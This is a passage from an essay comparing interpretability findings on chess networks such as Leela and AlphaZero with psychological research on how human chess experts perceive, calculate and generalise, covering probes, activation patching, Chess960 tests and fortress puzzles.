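| Qxh7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| fxg7, with check | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Qxd7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The last two columns are almost the same, which eases the worry that editing activations produces nonsense. Removing the pawn from the board gives the network an ordinary input, and the internal edit had nearly the same effect. Researchers could check the rook feature similarly by moving the knight off g7 so that the rook actually defends h7.

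The pawn protects the white queen on h3, so it is more relevant than it looks. When the researchers removed the pawn feature, a later feature connected with exchanging queens became 37 per cent weaker at h3. This later feature tends to be stronger when the player's own queen is protected. They conclude that without the pawn feature the network treats its queen as unprotected and favours moving it, whereas with the feature it treats the queen as safe and favours a more cautious move.

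The explanation is plausible, but the measured links are much weaker than the effect they are supposed to explain. Removing the pawn feature raised the probability of Qxh7 by about 62 percentage points. Suppressing the queen-exchange feature, with α set to −2, raised it by 3.6 points. The researchers also copied a feature for checks by an enemy rook or queen to g7, to imitate the danger there without the pawn. This lowered the probability of fxg7 by 3.2 points, while removing the pawn feature had lowered it by almost 35. Most of the pawn's influence must have come through other paths in the network, or through several features acting together.

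In this position, BT4's features affect its choice of move, but the network doesn't give them the importance that a grandmaster would. A grandmaster who saw the mate would stop caring whether the queen was protected, because the game would be over. In BT4, the queen's safety still seems to compete with the mate.

Another of the team's examples is closer to the grandmaster who recommends opening a line for a rook. BT4 gives a probability of 42.7 per cent to the knight sacrifice Ne5, the only move that keeps White's advantage. The researchers say that even strong players, such as the one rated above 2100 who helped with the study, may miss it and prefer a natural developing move like Bg2. The features behind Ne5 suggest that it opens the d-file for White's rook on d1, prepares a queen move to f7 and supports a later Bg2. A grandmaster might well give the same reasons. But "opens the d-file"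 is the researchers' reading of a group of features, and the example would be more convincing if they had blocked the file inside the network and found that the probability of Ne5 fell.

To see how general such patterns are, Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of the two moves the network rated highest. On average, the two sets shared roughly 13 features, or 7 per cent of all the features in the two sets combined. When the network rated one move far above the other, they shared only about three. So the network seems to evaluate each move using largely separate features, rather than assessing the position once in general terms and judging every move by that assessment. In the later layers, the relevant information gathers on the squares where the move starts and ends. A general judgement such as "my pieces are cramped" could still be among the shared features,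 or could influence every move slightly without ranking in the top 100 for any of them.

### How far to trust the names

These examples depend on the features meaning what their names suggest. Lin and colleagues wrote a chess rule for each of the features they selected and compared it with the squares where the feature was active. Precision is the share of active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule where the feature is active.

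| What the feature appears to mark | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own pawns | 100% | 100% |
| Squares the player's knight reaches | 100% | 61.3% |
| Squares the player's bishop reaches (layer 7) | 86.3% | 65.8% |
| Squares the player's bishop reaches (layer 8) | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Squares an enemy rook defends along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Queen exchanges | 74.6% | 49.5% |
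| Squares on which the enemy queen threatens to give mate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The names describe features for pieces and their movements well, but features for tactics less well. When the rook feature is active on a square, that square almost always fits the feature's rule, but the feature misses three-quarters of the squares that fit. The researchers think this is because several narrower features each cover some of those squares, so the rule is too broad for any one of them. If one feature covers rooks defending knights and another covers rooks defending pawns, the network has several specialized signals where a human expert has one idea. High precision alone doesn't show whether anything in the network connects those signals.

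The researchers also selected only features they could interpret, and they say that others remain obscure. Their replacements for parts of the network only approximate the originals, and for some parts capture as little as about 60 per cent of the variation in output. Any account based on these features therefore leaves out part of what the network does.

Three chess players, with ratings from above 1000 to above 2100, also scored features from 1 to 5 for how consistently each responded to the same thing, without knowing the feature's type. The feed-forward features averaged 4.15, the attention features 3.73, and the network's own neurons, the individual units in its feed-forward parts, 2.05. This agrees with the usual view that a single neuron mixes unrelated concepts, which is why researchers train replacements.

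A neuron could get a low score without mixing concepts in any one position, though. It might contribute one concept in one position and an unrelated concept in another, which would look inconsistent across positions.

Monroe and colleagues found similar features in a different chess network, Maia-3. They labelled the first 20 features from each layer and report that interpretable ones are common. Because the order of the features is arbitrary, this guards against choosing only the best examples. But they labelled each feature from the positions where it is most active, which shows what the feature responds to and not how the network uses it.

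### Is the reach of a bishop the same as mobility?

None of the features in the table measures mobility. The bishop features mark each square a bishop can reach, whereas mobility is a total over all the pieces, usually compared with the opponent's. In the mating position, White needed the bishop to control only h7, and the move would have worked just as well if the bishop could have reached no other square.

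The features are clearly ingredients of mobility, so the probes may have succeeded by adding them up. Take a bishop on g2 that can move to nine squares, or to four when a pawn blocks the long diagonal. A feature for the bishop's reach would be active on nine squares in the first case and on four in the second. A probe that weights every square equally would add these up to get the bishop's mobility, a total the network itself need not compute. If AlphaZero has features like Leela's, a probe could read mobility from it even if nothing in the network uses the total.

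Researchers could separate these possibilities by switching on the bishop's reach at several extra empty squares where nothing is happening, and checking whether the value head's forecast improves. If the forecast rises steadily with the number of squares, and does so for knights and rooks too, something in the network responds to freedom of movement in general. If it changes only when one of the squares is a target such as h7, the network is using the bishop's reach to find attacks, and "mobility" is the wrong name for what it encodes. Researchers should also compare these edits with real positions in which the bishop has more room.

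*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which is mainly about correct solutions that Leela's last layers override, comes closer to changing mobility itself. The researchers started from the network's preference for a Stockfish 8 concept, which they define as the average change in the concept that its moves would bring about:

preference for c = Σ p(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)],

where p(m) is the probability of move m. They calculated which small change to the activations would most increase this preference, averaged the answer over 10,000 positions, and then pushed the network in that direction, or the opposite one, while it solved puzzles. As a control, they also pushed it in 50 random directions.

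The terms for threats and king safety had the largest effects. For example, making the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats raised the share of puzzles it solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. The other terms, including mobility, had smaller and less consistent effects. This is weak evidence that the network doesn't use mobility, because most of these puzzles have a sharp tactical solution that rarely depends on a player's general freedom of movement.

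Even a large effect would not have shown that Leela represents mobility, because the researchers derived each direction from the network's moves rather than from any internal state that tracks the concept. Almost any network would have such a direction, even one that never computes how mobile its pieces are, since a change to the activations can raise the probability of moves that free the pieces. A better test would shift the network's activations along the direction that a mobility probe reads, using quiet positions, and check whether its forecast and moves change as they do when the pieces really have more room.

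## Whether the network thinks ahead as experts do

Even if AlphaZero's network uses mobility to choose a move, its process might be quite unlike a grandmaster's. A grandmaster who wants to open a line for a rook usually checks a few of the opponent's replies first. Psychologists have studied this kind of checking since the 1940s, and researchers have recently looked for something similar inside Leela.

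### How far ahead strong players look

De Groot's best-known think-aloud results come from a single middlegame position, in which players, including some of the world's strongest, looked for White's best move. In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) compares De Groot's figures with those of 48 Swiss players who tried the same position in 1986.

| Players | Minutes taken | First moves considered | Positions examined | Average depth | Quality of chosen move (0–5) |
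|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Groot's grandmasters (5) | 9.6 | 4.2 | 35 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| De Groot's experts (5) | 12.8 | 3.4 | 31 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Swiss masters (12) | 11.3 | 3.2 | 58 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Swiss experts (12) | 14.9 | 4.8 | 58 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Swiss class A players (12) | 18.5 | 6.5 | 57 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Swiss class B players (12) | 16.7 | 4.8 | 34 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

Depth counts each side's moves separately, so a depth of six means three moves by each player. "Expert" here means a strong club player, rated 2000 to 2200 in the Swiss group. Classes A and B are the next two levels down.

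De Groot's grandmasters searched about as much as his experts but chose far better moves. He concluded that grandmasters win by recognising patterns, not by calculating more. The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that the experiment was so small it could easily have missed a real difference in depth. The Swiss results partly support Holding, because average depth grew by about 0.6 moves for every 200 Elo points. However, the number of positions examined did not differ reliably between skill levels.

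Search still explained only part of the masters' advantage. A player's rating accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in the quality of the chosen move, and for 18 per cent after Gobet allowed for how much and how deeply each player searched. A class A player searched the longest line in the Swiss study, 23 moves. Gobet suggests that this player couldn't judge the positions he was reaching and so didn't know when to stop.

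Later studies differ on whether stronger players search more. In one, a grandmaster and an international master examined an average of 23 positions, while players of about master strength examined 52. According to *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet then used very complex positions and found that stronger players searched more and deeper, sometimes examining ten times as many positions as players in earlier research. They concluded that experts rely on recognition in simple positions and calculate when they have to. *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011) repeated de Groot's task with 22 players, including six grandmasters. The top players searched faster than the others, but the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

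The clearest evidence that people plan further ahead as they improve comes from a simpler game than chess, a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a 4-by-9 board. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) built a computer model that scores positions by simple features, such as three in a row, searches ahead from the most promising moves, and sometimes overlooks a feature. They fitted the model to each person's moves and defined that person's planning depth as the length of the main line in the fitted model's search.

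Thirty people played five sessions each, and their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. They gained 90 Elo points in all, of which the researchers attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. Planning depth also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile app. But when players had more time per move, they planned deeper without playing better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

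These depths are inferred from a model, not measured. The estimate for most people was four to six moves, which van Opheusden and colleagues think is too high because the model often keeps searching after its choice has settled. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* reports that the model searches for an average of 636 steps per move, whereas de Groot's grandmasters mentioned 35 positions. People may consider many positions that they never mention, or the model may search much more than they do to reach similar moves. The increase in depth with practice is more reliable than the depth estimates themselves, because it appeared under several versions of the model.

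### Thirty-five positions and forty-six million

AlphaZero's search examines 80,000 positions a second. In the 9.6 minutes that de Groot's grandmasters took on average, it would examine 46 million, or about 1.3 million for each position a grandmaster examined. The Swiss masters mentioned 4.8 positions a minute. At that rate, one of them would need nearly twelve days without a break to cover the 80,000 positions that AlphaZero examines in a second.

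The number of positions AlphaZero examines depends on whether we count its search or only its network. Even the modest search in its training games used 800 simulations per move, about 23 times the 35 positions a grandmaster considers, while the network alone receives one position. If the network finds strong moves from that one position, it must either do without the future positions that a grandmaster imagines or compute something about them internally.

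### A future move inside the network

The network might have learned some form of look-ahead when its policy head was trained to match the search, or it might have learned only that certain kinds of move tend to be good. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues used puzzles from Lichess to try to distinguish these possibilities.

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where Black has to take it with a pawn. White then moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move, which the researchers call the third move because they count the pawn capture as the second. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the roughly 22,500 that the main network could solve but a weaker Leela network could not.

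Their patching test replaces part of the network's activity. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affected the main network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran the original position through the main network, but at one square in one layer they substituted the activations from the altered position. They measured the effect on the correct move in log odds,

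log odds = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the move's probability. At the third move's destination, h4 in the example, the substitution in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. That is enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Apart from the altered square and the destinations of the first and third moves, 61 squares remain. Even the most influential of these in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50 per cent to 37.

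In another test, the researchers removed attention links. One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination square to the first move's, for example from h4 to g6. The head has 4,096 links, one for every pair of squares. Setting the link between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together.

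They also blocked information from leaving the third move's destination square through the heads that match how the moving piece moves. For a rook move to h4, this would stop later layers from computing what a rook there could attack. The blocking lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles that continue beyond the third move. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece had little effect.

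Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. It gives every square y a score,

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t),

where h_y is the list of activations at square y, h_t is the list at the first move's destination, and U and V are tables of weights that the probe learns. The square with the highest score is the prediction. The probe was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random parameters.

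The probe shows only that the network encodes the third move. The patching and attention tests show that its choice of first move depends on information stored at the third move's square, and that this information travels along a route consistent with look-ahead. The evidence that the network uses the third move is much stronger than any evidence that it uses mobility.

But the evidence comes from positions chosen to require calculation, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. In 83 per cent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The square of the opponent's reply also seemed to matter little in its own right, which is odd if the network is looking ahead, because a player normally has to consider what the opponent will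 do. The researchers suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

We also can't assume that AlphaZero works the same way, because its convolutions can't link distant squares in one step, as Leela's attention heads can.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

Diogo Cruz extended these experiments in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. His probes could still predict the destination of the fifth move and, much less accurately, that of the seventh. Patching the fifth move's square also affected the first move in most kinds of puzzle he tested.

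The effect depended strongly on how the squares in the line were related. Cruz labelled each kind of puzzle by the squares its moves go to. In a 112 puzzle, the opponent captures on the first move's square and the third move goes elsewhere, while in a 123 puzzle all three squares differ. The layer-12 head was most important in 112 puzzles. It also seemed to respond to the same pattern later in a line, when the opponent recaptured on the fourth move and the player moved elsewhere on the fifth. The network therefore seems to reuse one mechanism at different distances into the future. But it also has specialised parts, since the layer-12 head matters more when the line ends in checkmate and another head in the same layer seems to matter more when it doesn't.

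Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line. He selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to each of which the network assigned a probability of around one half. When he disrupted the network's information about the third move of one line, the first move of the other line often became more likely. A network that compared the two lines would behave this way.

Cruz says he can't tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching, but human experts do both. Gobet suggests that masters learn whole sequences of moves together with the patterns that prompt them, so they can foresee several moves without much conscious search. A master who sees the knight sacrifice on g6 may remember the idea from other games and only need to check that the rook can reach h4. Leela's look-ahead could be closer to this kind of recall than to calculating an unfamiliar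 line move by move.

### Solutions that the last layers override

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek investigate whether look-ahead determines the move that Leela's network chooses. To find the move it would choose if it stopped early, they switch off the contributions of all layers after a given one and apply the policy head to the result.

The network's early choices are weak but not random. In one mate-in-two puzzle, its top choice is first a queen move, then a capture, then a check, then a quiet rook move, and only at the end the correct knight sacrifice on g3. When Sandmann and colleagues played the layers against one another, the choices made before the first layer had a rating of 351. The rating was only 1117 three layers before the final one, then rose to 1356, 1670 and 2268 over the last three layers.

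Sometimes the network favours the correct move in a middle layer but prefers a different move later. The researchers call these cases forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them and 23,601 puzzles that the network solves, using almost the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues. They also required the network to favour each later move of the solution once the earlier ones had been played, to ensure that it could follow the winning line.

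The solutions the network forgets are mostly aggressive. In 87.3 per cent of the puzzles, the player has to sacrifice material, and over three-quarters of the correct first moves give check. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate. In 68.3 per cent of cases, the network replaces the correct move with a quiet one.

To test whether failed look-ahead explains these errors, the researchers repeated all three of Jenner's tests. They found that look-ahead was still working, though it was somewhat harder to detect. The third move's square still had an unusually large effect. In one mate in two, cutting the single link in the layer-12 head reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. Probes predicted the third move's destination with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In 63.4 per cent of the puzzles, the correct move still ranked first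 just before the last layer's feed-forward part, so the switch to a wrong move often happens in this final step before the policy head.

The researchers attribute the forgetting to a general preference for safe play that the network has learned. They found that the early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king, while the late layers put more weight on the player's own safety. They then pushed the activations in layer 13 in a direction that makes the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, using a strength chosen on other puzzles. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, or about 6,200.

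This is good evidence that caution contributes to the error, but the push may do more than remove an override. With the push, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in a general set that no layer had solved before. Making the network less cautious will help with almost any set of puzzles in which the answer is usually a sacrifice. Positions in which a tempting sacrifice fails would be a useful control. If the push made the network play many of these failing sacrifices too, it would be making the network generally reckless rather than restoring solutions it had already found. In the general set, the network gained 519 puzzles with the push but lost 129 that it had previously solved.

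### A failure of the network or of its training?

Leela's network is trained to match the results of search, not to solve puzzles, so it could favour the quiet moves because the search does. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the training search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the search spent 93.1 per cent of its visits on the correct move, and that move got the most visits in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles.

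The training loss would therefore have penalised the network's choice heavily. If the search puts 93 per cent of its visits on a sacrifice to which the network gives a probability of 6 per cent, the sacrifice alone adds −0.93 × ln 0.06, or about 2.6, to the loss. At a probability of 50 per cent, it would add only about 0.6. In 77.5 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's choices one layer before the end were closer to the search's result than its final choices were.

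This is why the researchers attribute the fault to the network and not to its training target. The positions most likely never came up in training, so the network was never corrected on them and applied a habit that works in other positions. In a sense this is still a shortcoming of training, which included too few of the right examples even though it supplied the right kind of answer. The habit is also useful on puzzles that the network solves, where the final layer helps the full engine find the move with less search.

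### How a familiar mate hides a faster one

Human experts also miss wins that they are able to find. In one such error, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect, a familiar solution comes to mind and keeps the person from seeing a better one.

In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave strong players a position with two wins and asked them to find the shortest one. One was a smothered mate in five moves, a well-known pattern in which a knight mates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. The researchers then moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and showed the new position to the players who had missed the shorter win.

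| Players | Found the shorter mate with the smothered mate available | Found it with the smothered mate removed |
|---|---|---|
| International masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average players) | not tested | 0% |

The familiar mate made international masters perform about as well as class A players, who are roughly 600 Elo points weaker. The same researchers stress in *Inflexibility of Experts* that stronger players were less prone to the effect, as the table shows.

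Eye movements suggest how it works. Candidate masters said they were looking for a shorter win, but their eyes kept returning to the squares of the smothered mate. They spent little time looking at the squares needed for the shorter win.

Leela's forgotten puzzles partly resemble the human players' mistake. In both cases a strong player misses a win within its ability because it relies on something that usually works. But the human players seem never to find the shorter mate, because their attention stays on the familiar one. Leela's network finds the correct move, favours it for a while, and then abandons it. Leela also has a general preference for safety, whereas the players had a particular combination in mind, the smothered mate, which is risky because it usually involves a queen sacrifice. A closer human parallel would be someone who works out a sacrifice, loses confidence in it and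 plays something solid.

Researchers could test the resemblance by copying the psychologists' design. They could change each forgotten puzzle so that the quiet move is no longer available but the sacrifice still works. If the network then played the sacrifice, the quiet move would have been blocking it, somewhat as the smothered mate blocks the shorter win. If the network switched to another quiet move, the error would be general rather than tied to one particular move.

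It also matters how bad the familiar move is. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that when the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts avoided it and gradually looked away from it. The puzzles in Leela's tests have one clearly best move, but the alternatives don't always lose. Separating the forgotten puzzles by how bad the replacement move is would show whether the network, like the experts, avoids familiar moves when they are blunders.

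### A network with a skill setting

One might expect networks trained to imitate human players to think more like people. Maia-3 is one such network, and like Maia-2, it takes a player's rating as part of its input. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used this input to study what changes inside a network when it plays better. Since the parameters stay the same, any difference must come from the rating.

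Litman removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the score of a given move changed. The average depth of the important heads is

centre = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect,

where both sums run over all the heads. If half the total effect came from layer 2 and half from layer 6, the centre would be at layer 4. For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, the centre moved 0.88 layers deeper between the lowest and highest ratings, in a network of eight layers. For similar forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it moved by 0.52 to 0.55 layers.

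Litman compares this shift to later layers with the finding that people plan further ahead as they gain expertise. However, later layers of the network don't correspond to later moves in the game. Quiet moves and blunders also came to depend on later layers as the rating rose. If the shift reflected look-ahead, it should be larger for longer combinations, but it was no larger for mates in three than for mates in one.

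Litman's own account of the mechanism fits the evidence better. One head in an early layer, which seems to pick out valuable pieces near each other, contributes about the same at every rating. Two heads in later layers contribute four to eight times as much to knight forks at high ratings as at low ones, and at least one of them closely matches the geometry of knight moves. The stronger setting adds more precise recognition to the rough early recognition. This somewhat resembles how the four-in-a-row players improved, since they gained at least as much from overlooking less as from planning further.

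Maia-3 also shows why imitating human moves can't establish whether a network thinks ahead as people do. It is trained to predict the moves people make, not to reach them in the same way. For example, a network can predict that a 1200-rated player will miss a fork through a process unlike the one that leads the player to miss it.

### Where the processes match

Experts and these networks both narrow the choice to a few moves before any long calculation. The Swiss masters considered 3.2 first moves on average. In the mate-in-one position that Lin and colleagues studied, the policy head gave three moves a combined probability of 91 per cent. Both acquire this selectivity through practice. Gobet argues that masters use learned patterns to find good moves and to judge the position, and that this judgement helps them decide when to stop searching. The policy and value heads serve similar purposes.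 This learned intuition is the strongest resemblance between experts and the networks, though it doesn't show that they learn the same patterns.

The network and human experts are much less alike in how they calculate. In the think-aloud records, players follow one line and then another, considering four or five positions a minute. Leela's network processes alternative lines in the same pass, apparently with little exchange of information between them, and Lin and colleagues found that it uses largely separate features for different candidate moves. It also represents a future move mainly by changing what it stores at the move's destination square. The experiments give no evidence that it builds a complete picture of the later position, as a player might.

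People can also reconsider a move. In the Swiss study, masters returned immediately to the same first move 4.9 times on average, compared with 1.7 times for class B players. Chassy and colleagues report that players at all levels tended to improve on their first choice in complex positions when they had more time. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* describes the proposal that people manage with limited resources partly by deciding when and how to use them. A network without search applies the same layers to an obvious recapture as to a difficult sacrifice. Its preferences change from layer to layer, but it can't extend its computation to re-examine a move.

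In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's own value head gives a better forecast for the position after the correct move than for the one after the move the network chose. A player who compared the two positions would switch to the correct move. The network could compare them only if it received each position as a new input, which the search provides. With enough search, the full engine recovers the forgotten solutions. AlphaZero's search likewise returns repeatedly to promising moves, somewhat as the Swiss masters did, though because its engineers designed it to.

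## Whether its knowledge holds in unfamiliar positions

Chess players call a bishop "bad" when its own side's pawns stand on the same colour squares as it does and shut it in. An article from the Psychonomic Society shows two boards that look nothing alike but on which an expert may still see a bad bishop. Someone who had only memorised the first board could not use it to understand the second.

Unfamiliar positions can help distinguish a concept from a stock of memorised patterns. The test is whether a signal for something like mobility keeps tracking mobility on boards unlike any the network trained on. This is a simpler test than Evans's generality constraint, which is about which thoughts a thinker can combine.

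### Shuffling the back rank

In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 orders, the same for both sides. Memorised openings are useless, but the centre and the open files still matter because the pieces move as usual and the aim is still checkmate.

Lomasov and colleagues used this variant in October 2025 to test six concepts. For standard chess, they took positions from a collection that experts had sorted by theme. For Chess960, they chose 240 positions from high-level games, 40 per concept, and players rated above 2200 labelled them. They tried to detect the concepts in a network's activations with three methods: Schut's search for a sparse direction, logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum into a probability), and a small neural network that takes the activations for the whole position as input. The table gives the results for the sparse method, trained on standard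 chess.

| Concept | Accuracy in standard chess | Accuracy in Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts (secure advanced squares) | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

The researchers describe the loss as 10 to 20 per cent, but their detailed results show smaller falls. Across the six concepts and three methods, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6. But if guessing would score 50 per cent, the sparse method lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing when its average accuracy fell from 82 to 74 per cent.

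Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns, but the probes could also be at fault. If central pawn play in standard chess usually goes with a castled king, a probe might use the castled king as a clue and do worse in Chess960, even if the network encoded the pawn play just as well. Probes trained on Chess960 would avoid this problem, and the sparse method averaged only 72 per cent there. That suggests the concepts are harder to read in shuffled positions, though 40 examples per concept is very few for a probe with 1,024 weights. The researchers also report no comparison with the raw input, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy in either game is due to the network's processing.

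The early layers matched human concepts better than the late ones, with accuracy typically 70 to 85 per cent in layers 2 to 5 and 50 to 65 per cent by layer 15. In Chess960, the sparse method's accuracy for central pawn play dropped from 75 per cent at layer 2 to below 50 per cent at layer 15, no better than guessing. The early layers' higher accuracy may partly reflect information left over from the board input, which can't be ruled out without the raw-input comparison.

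The study also tested a different model from AlphaZero, a transformer with 270 million parameters trained to reproduce Stockfish's evaluations of positions from human games. It never played against itself, so its weaknesses can't show what self-play produces. AlphaZero's first training games were nearly random and must have contained stranger positions than human games do, which might have given it more general knowledge. But AlphaZero never started a game from a shuffled back rank either. The study is a good reason to run the same test on AlphaZero or Leela, but we can't predict the result from it.

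### Playing the shuffled game

Researchers can also test a network's knowledge by seeing how well it plays. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer of the same size on nearly the same data, after removing every position that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens. They then tested the model on puzzles containing such positions. It chose Stockfish's preferred move in 67.7 per cent of them, compared with 70.5 per cent of ordinary puzzles.

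On far stranger boards, with up to 15 white knights, 90 per cent of its moves were still legal but only 2 per cent matched Stockfish's first choice. Its knowledge of how the pieces move therefore generalised much further than its knowledge of which moves are good.

The model's results in Chess960 depended on the opponent. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960. On Lichess, where it played people as well as other programs, its rating was 1550 in standard chess, ahead of 48.5 per cent of players, and 1571 in Chess960, ahead of 42.9 per cent. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches the same way in both games, whereas people also rely on patterns and openings they have memorised. The comparison is rough because the researchers couldn't control who played the model on Lichess. But if their explanation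 is right, people also lose much of what the network loses in Chess960.

### What human experts lose

Psychologists have measured this kind of loss in people since the 1970s. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) studied three players, from a master to a novice. The players looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. In another task, they copied a position that stayed in view. Chase and Simon used the pauses in the first task and the glances in the second to work out which pieces each player had grouped together.

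After seeing a position from a real game for five seconds, strong club players can put back about 72 per cent of the pieces, good amateurs about half and novices about a third, while masters can put back even more than strong club players. But when Chase and Simon placed the pieces at random, players at every level recalled only three or four on average, and masters had almost no advantage.

They explained this by chunks, which are groups of pieces that a player remembers as single units. A novice sees a king on g1, a rook on f1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2 as five pieces, while a master sees them as one chunk. Short-term memory holds only about half a dozen units, so a player with larger chunks can remember more pieces. The usual estimate is that a master has stored about 50,000 chunks. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* adds that some chunks are linked to useful information,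 such as which moves tend to be good in that kind of position.

Players remembered more than this theory could explain. According to *Development and validation of the scale of aesthetics and creativity in chess*, psychologists extended the theory with templates, larger structures that experts retrieve from long-term memory. A template might hold the pawn formation of a well-known opening, with slots for the pieces that vary from game to game.

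Later work also corrected the claim about random boards. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon combined 13 chess studies and found that stronger players recalled random positions slightly better. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) extended the analysis to fields such as music and programming. Experts beat novices in 49 of 55 experiments. The correlation between expertise and recall of random material was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished weak results. Sala and Gobet argue that chunks explain this well, since a few familiar groups of pieces will turn up by chance on any random board. Theories that experts remember only a position's overall meaning can't explain it, because random positions have no overall meaning.

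Human chess knowledge is tied to particular squares and openings. Players recall a position less well in mirror image, although every relation between the pieces is the same. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), tested experts of similar strength who specialised in different openings. In their own openings, the players recalled positions and solved problems about as well as players one standard deviation stronger, which is roughly the gap between a master and a grandmaster. In unfamiliar positions, they considered more moves but followed each less far.

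### When a drop would count

A grandmaster who plays only at master level in an unfamiliar opening still has her concept of an active piece, but she lacks the patterns that help her apply it quickly. A network's accuracy could fall in Chess960 for the same reason, so a moderate drop can't show that it lacks the concept.

The size of the drop is hard to interpret until people have taken the same test. Lomasov and colleagues could ask strong players who hadn't seen the labels to sort both sets of positions. If the players agreed with the labels 95 per cent of the time in standard chess and 87 per cent in Chess960, the network's fall of about eight points would be unremarkable. If they scored 95 per cent in both, the network's fall would need explaining. A fall to the level of an untrained network would be stronger evidence that the network hadn't learned the concept, if people still did well.

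The kind of error matters more than how far accuracy drops in unfamiliar positions. For example, a signal that normally tracks mobility might turn out to follow the number of pieces whenever the two disagree. It would then never have been a signal for mobility, even though its average accuracy might hardly fall because such positions may be rare. The problem would be worse if the network stayed confident in its mistake after a long search, or if correcting the mistake on one example did not help on the next.

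### Positions built to fool AlphaZero

AlphaZero itself has made some errors of this kind. For *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues retrained the system and tested it on 53 puzzles. Many were fortresses, in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely behind a barrier. AlphaZero solved fewer than 4 per cent of the puzzles, even with a million simulations per position. The researchers note that people can solve most puzzles that confuse engines in this way.

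One of the puzzles is named after the mathematician Roger Penrose. White has a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks and three bishops. But pawns wall in Black's queen and rooks, which have no legal moves, and White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. If White captures a rook, the wall opens and White loses.

AlphaZero's policy head gave every legal move about the same probability. The position is a draw, but the value head predicted a win for White and the search predicted a loss. Counting material would also have predicted a loss, so the value head may have partly accounted for the trapped pieces.

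The researchers then let AlphaZero start training games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions, and it solved 96 per cent of them. When they trained it on a random part of the set and tested it on the rest, it solved 88 per cent. But when they trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on another, it solved only 12 per cent. A player who understood the first fortress should do better on the second, so AlphaZero seems to have learned to handle one family of positions rather than what makes a fortress hold.

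These results exaggerate how often AlphaZero goes wrong, because chess players composed the puzzles to trick computers and the researchers used a smaller, weaker training set-up for this test. The results also concern fortresses, so AlphaZero could still understand mobility well in more ordinary positions.

### A ring of stones

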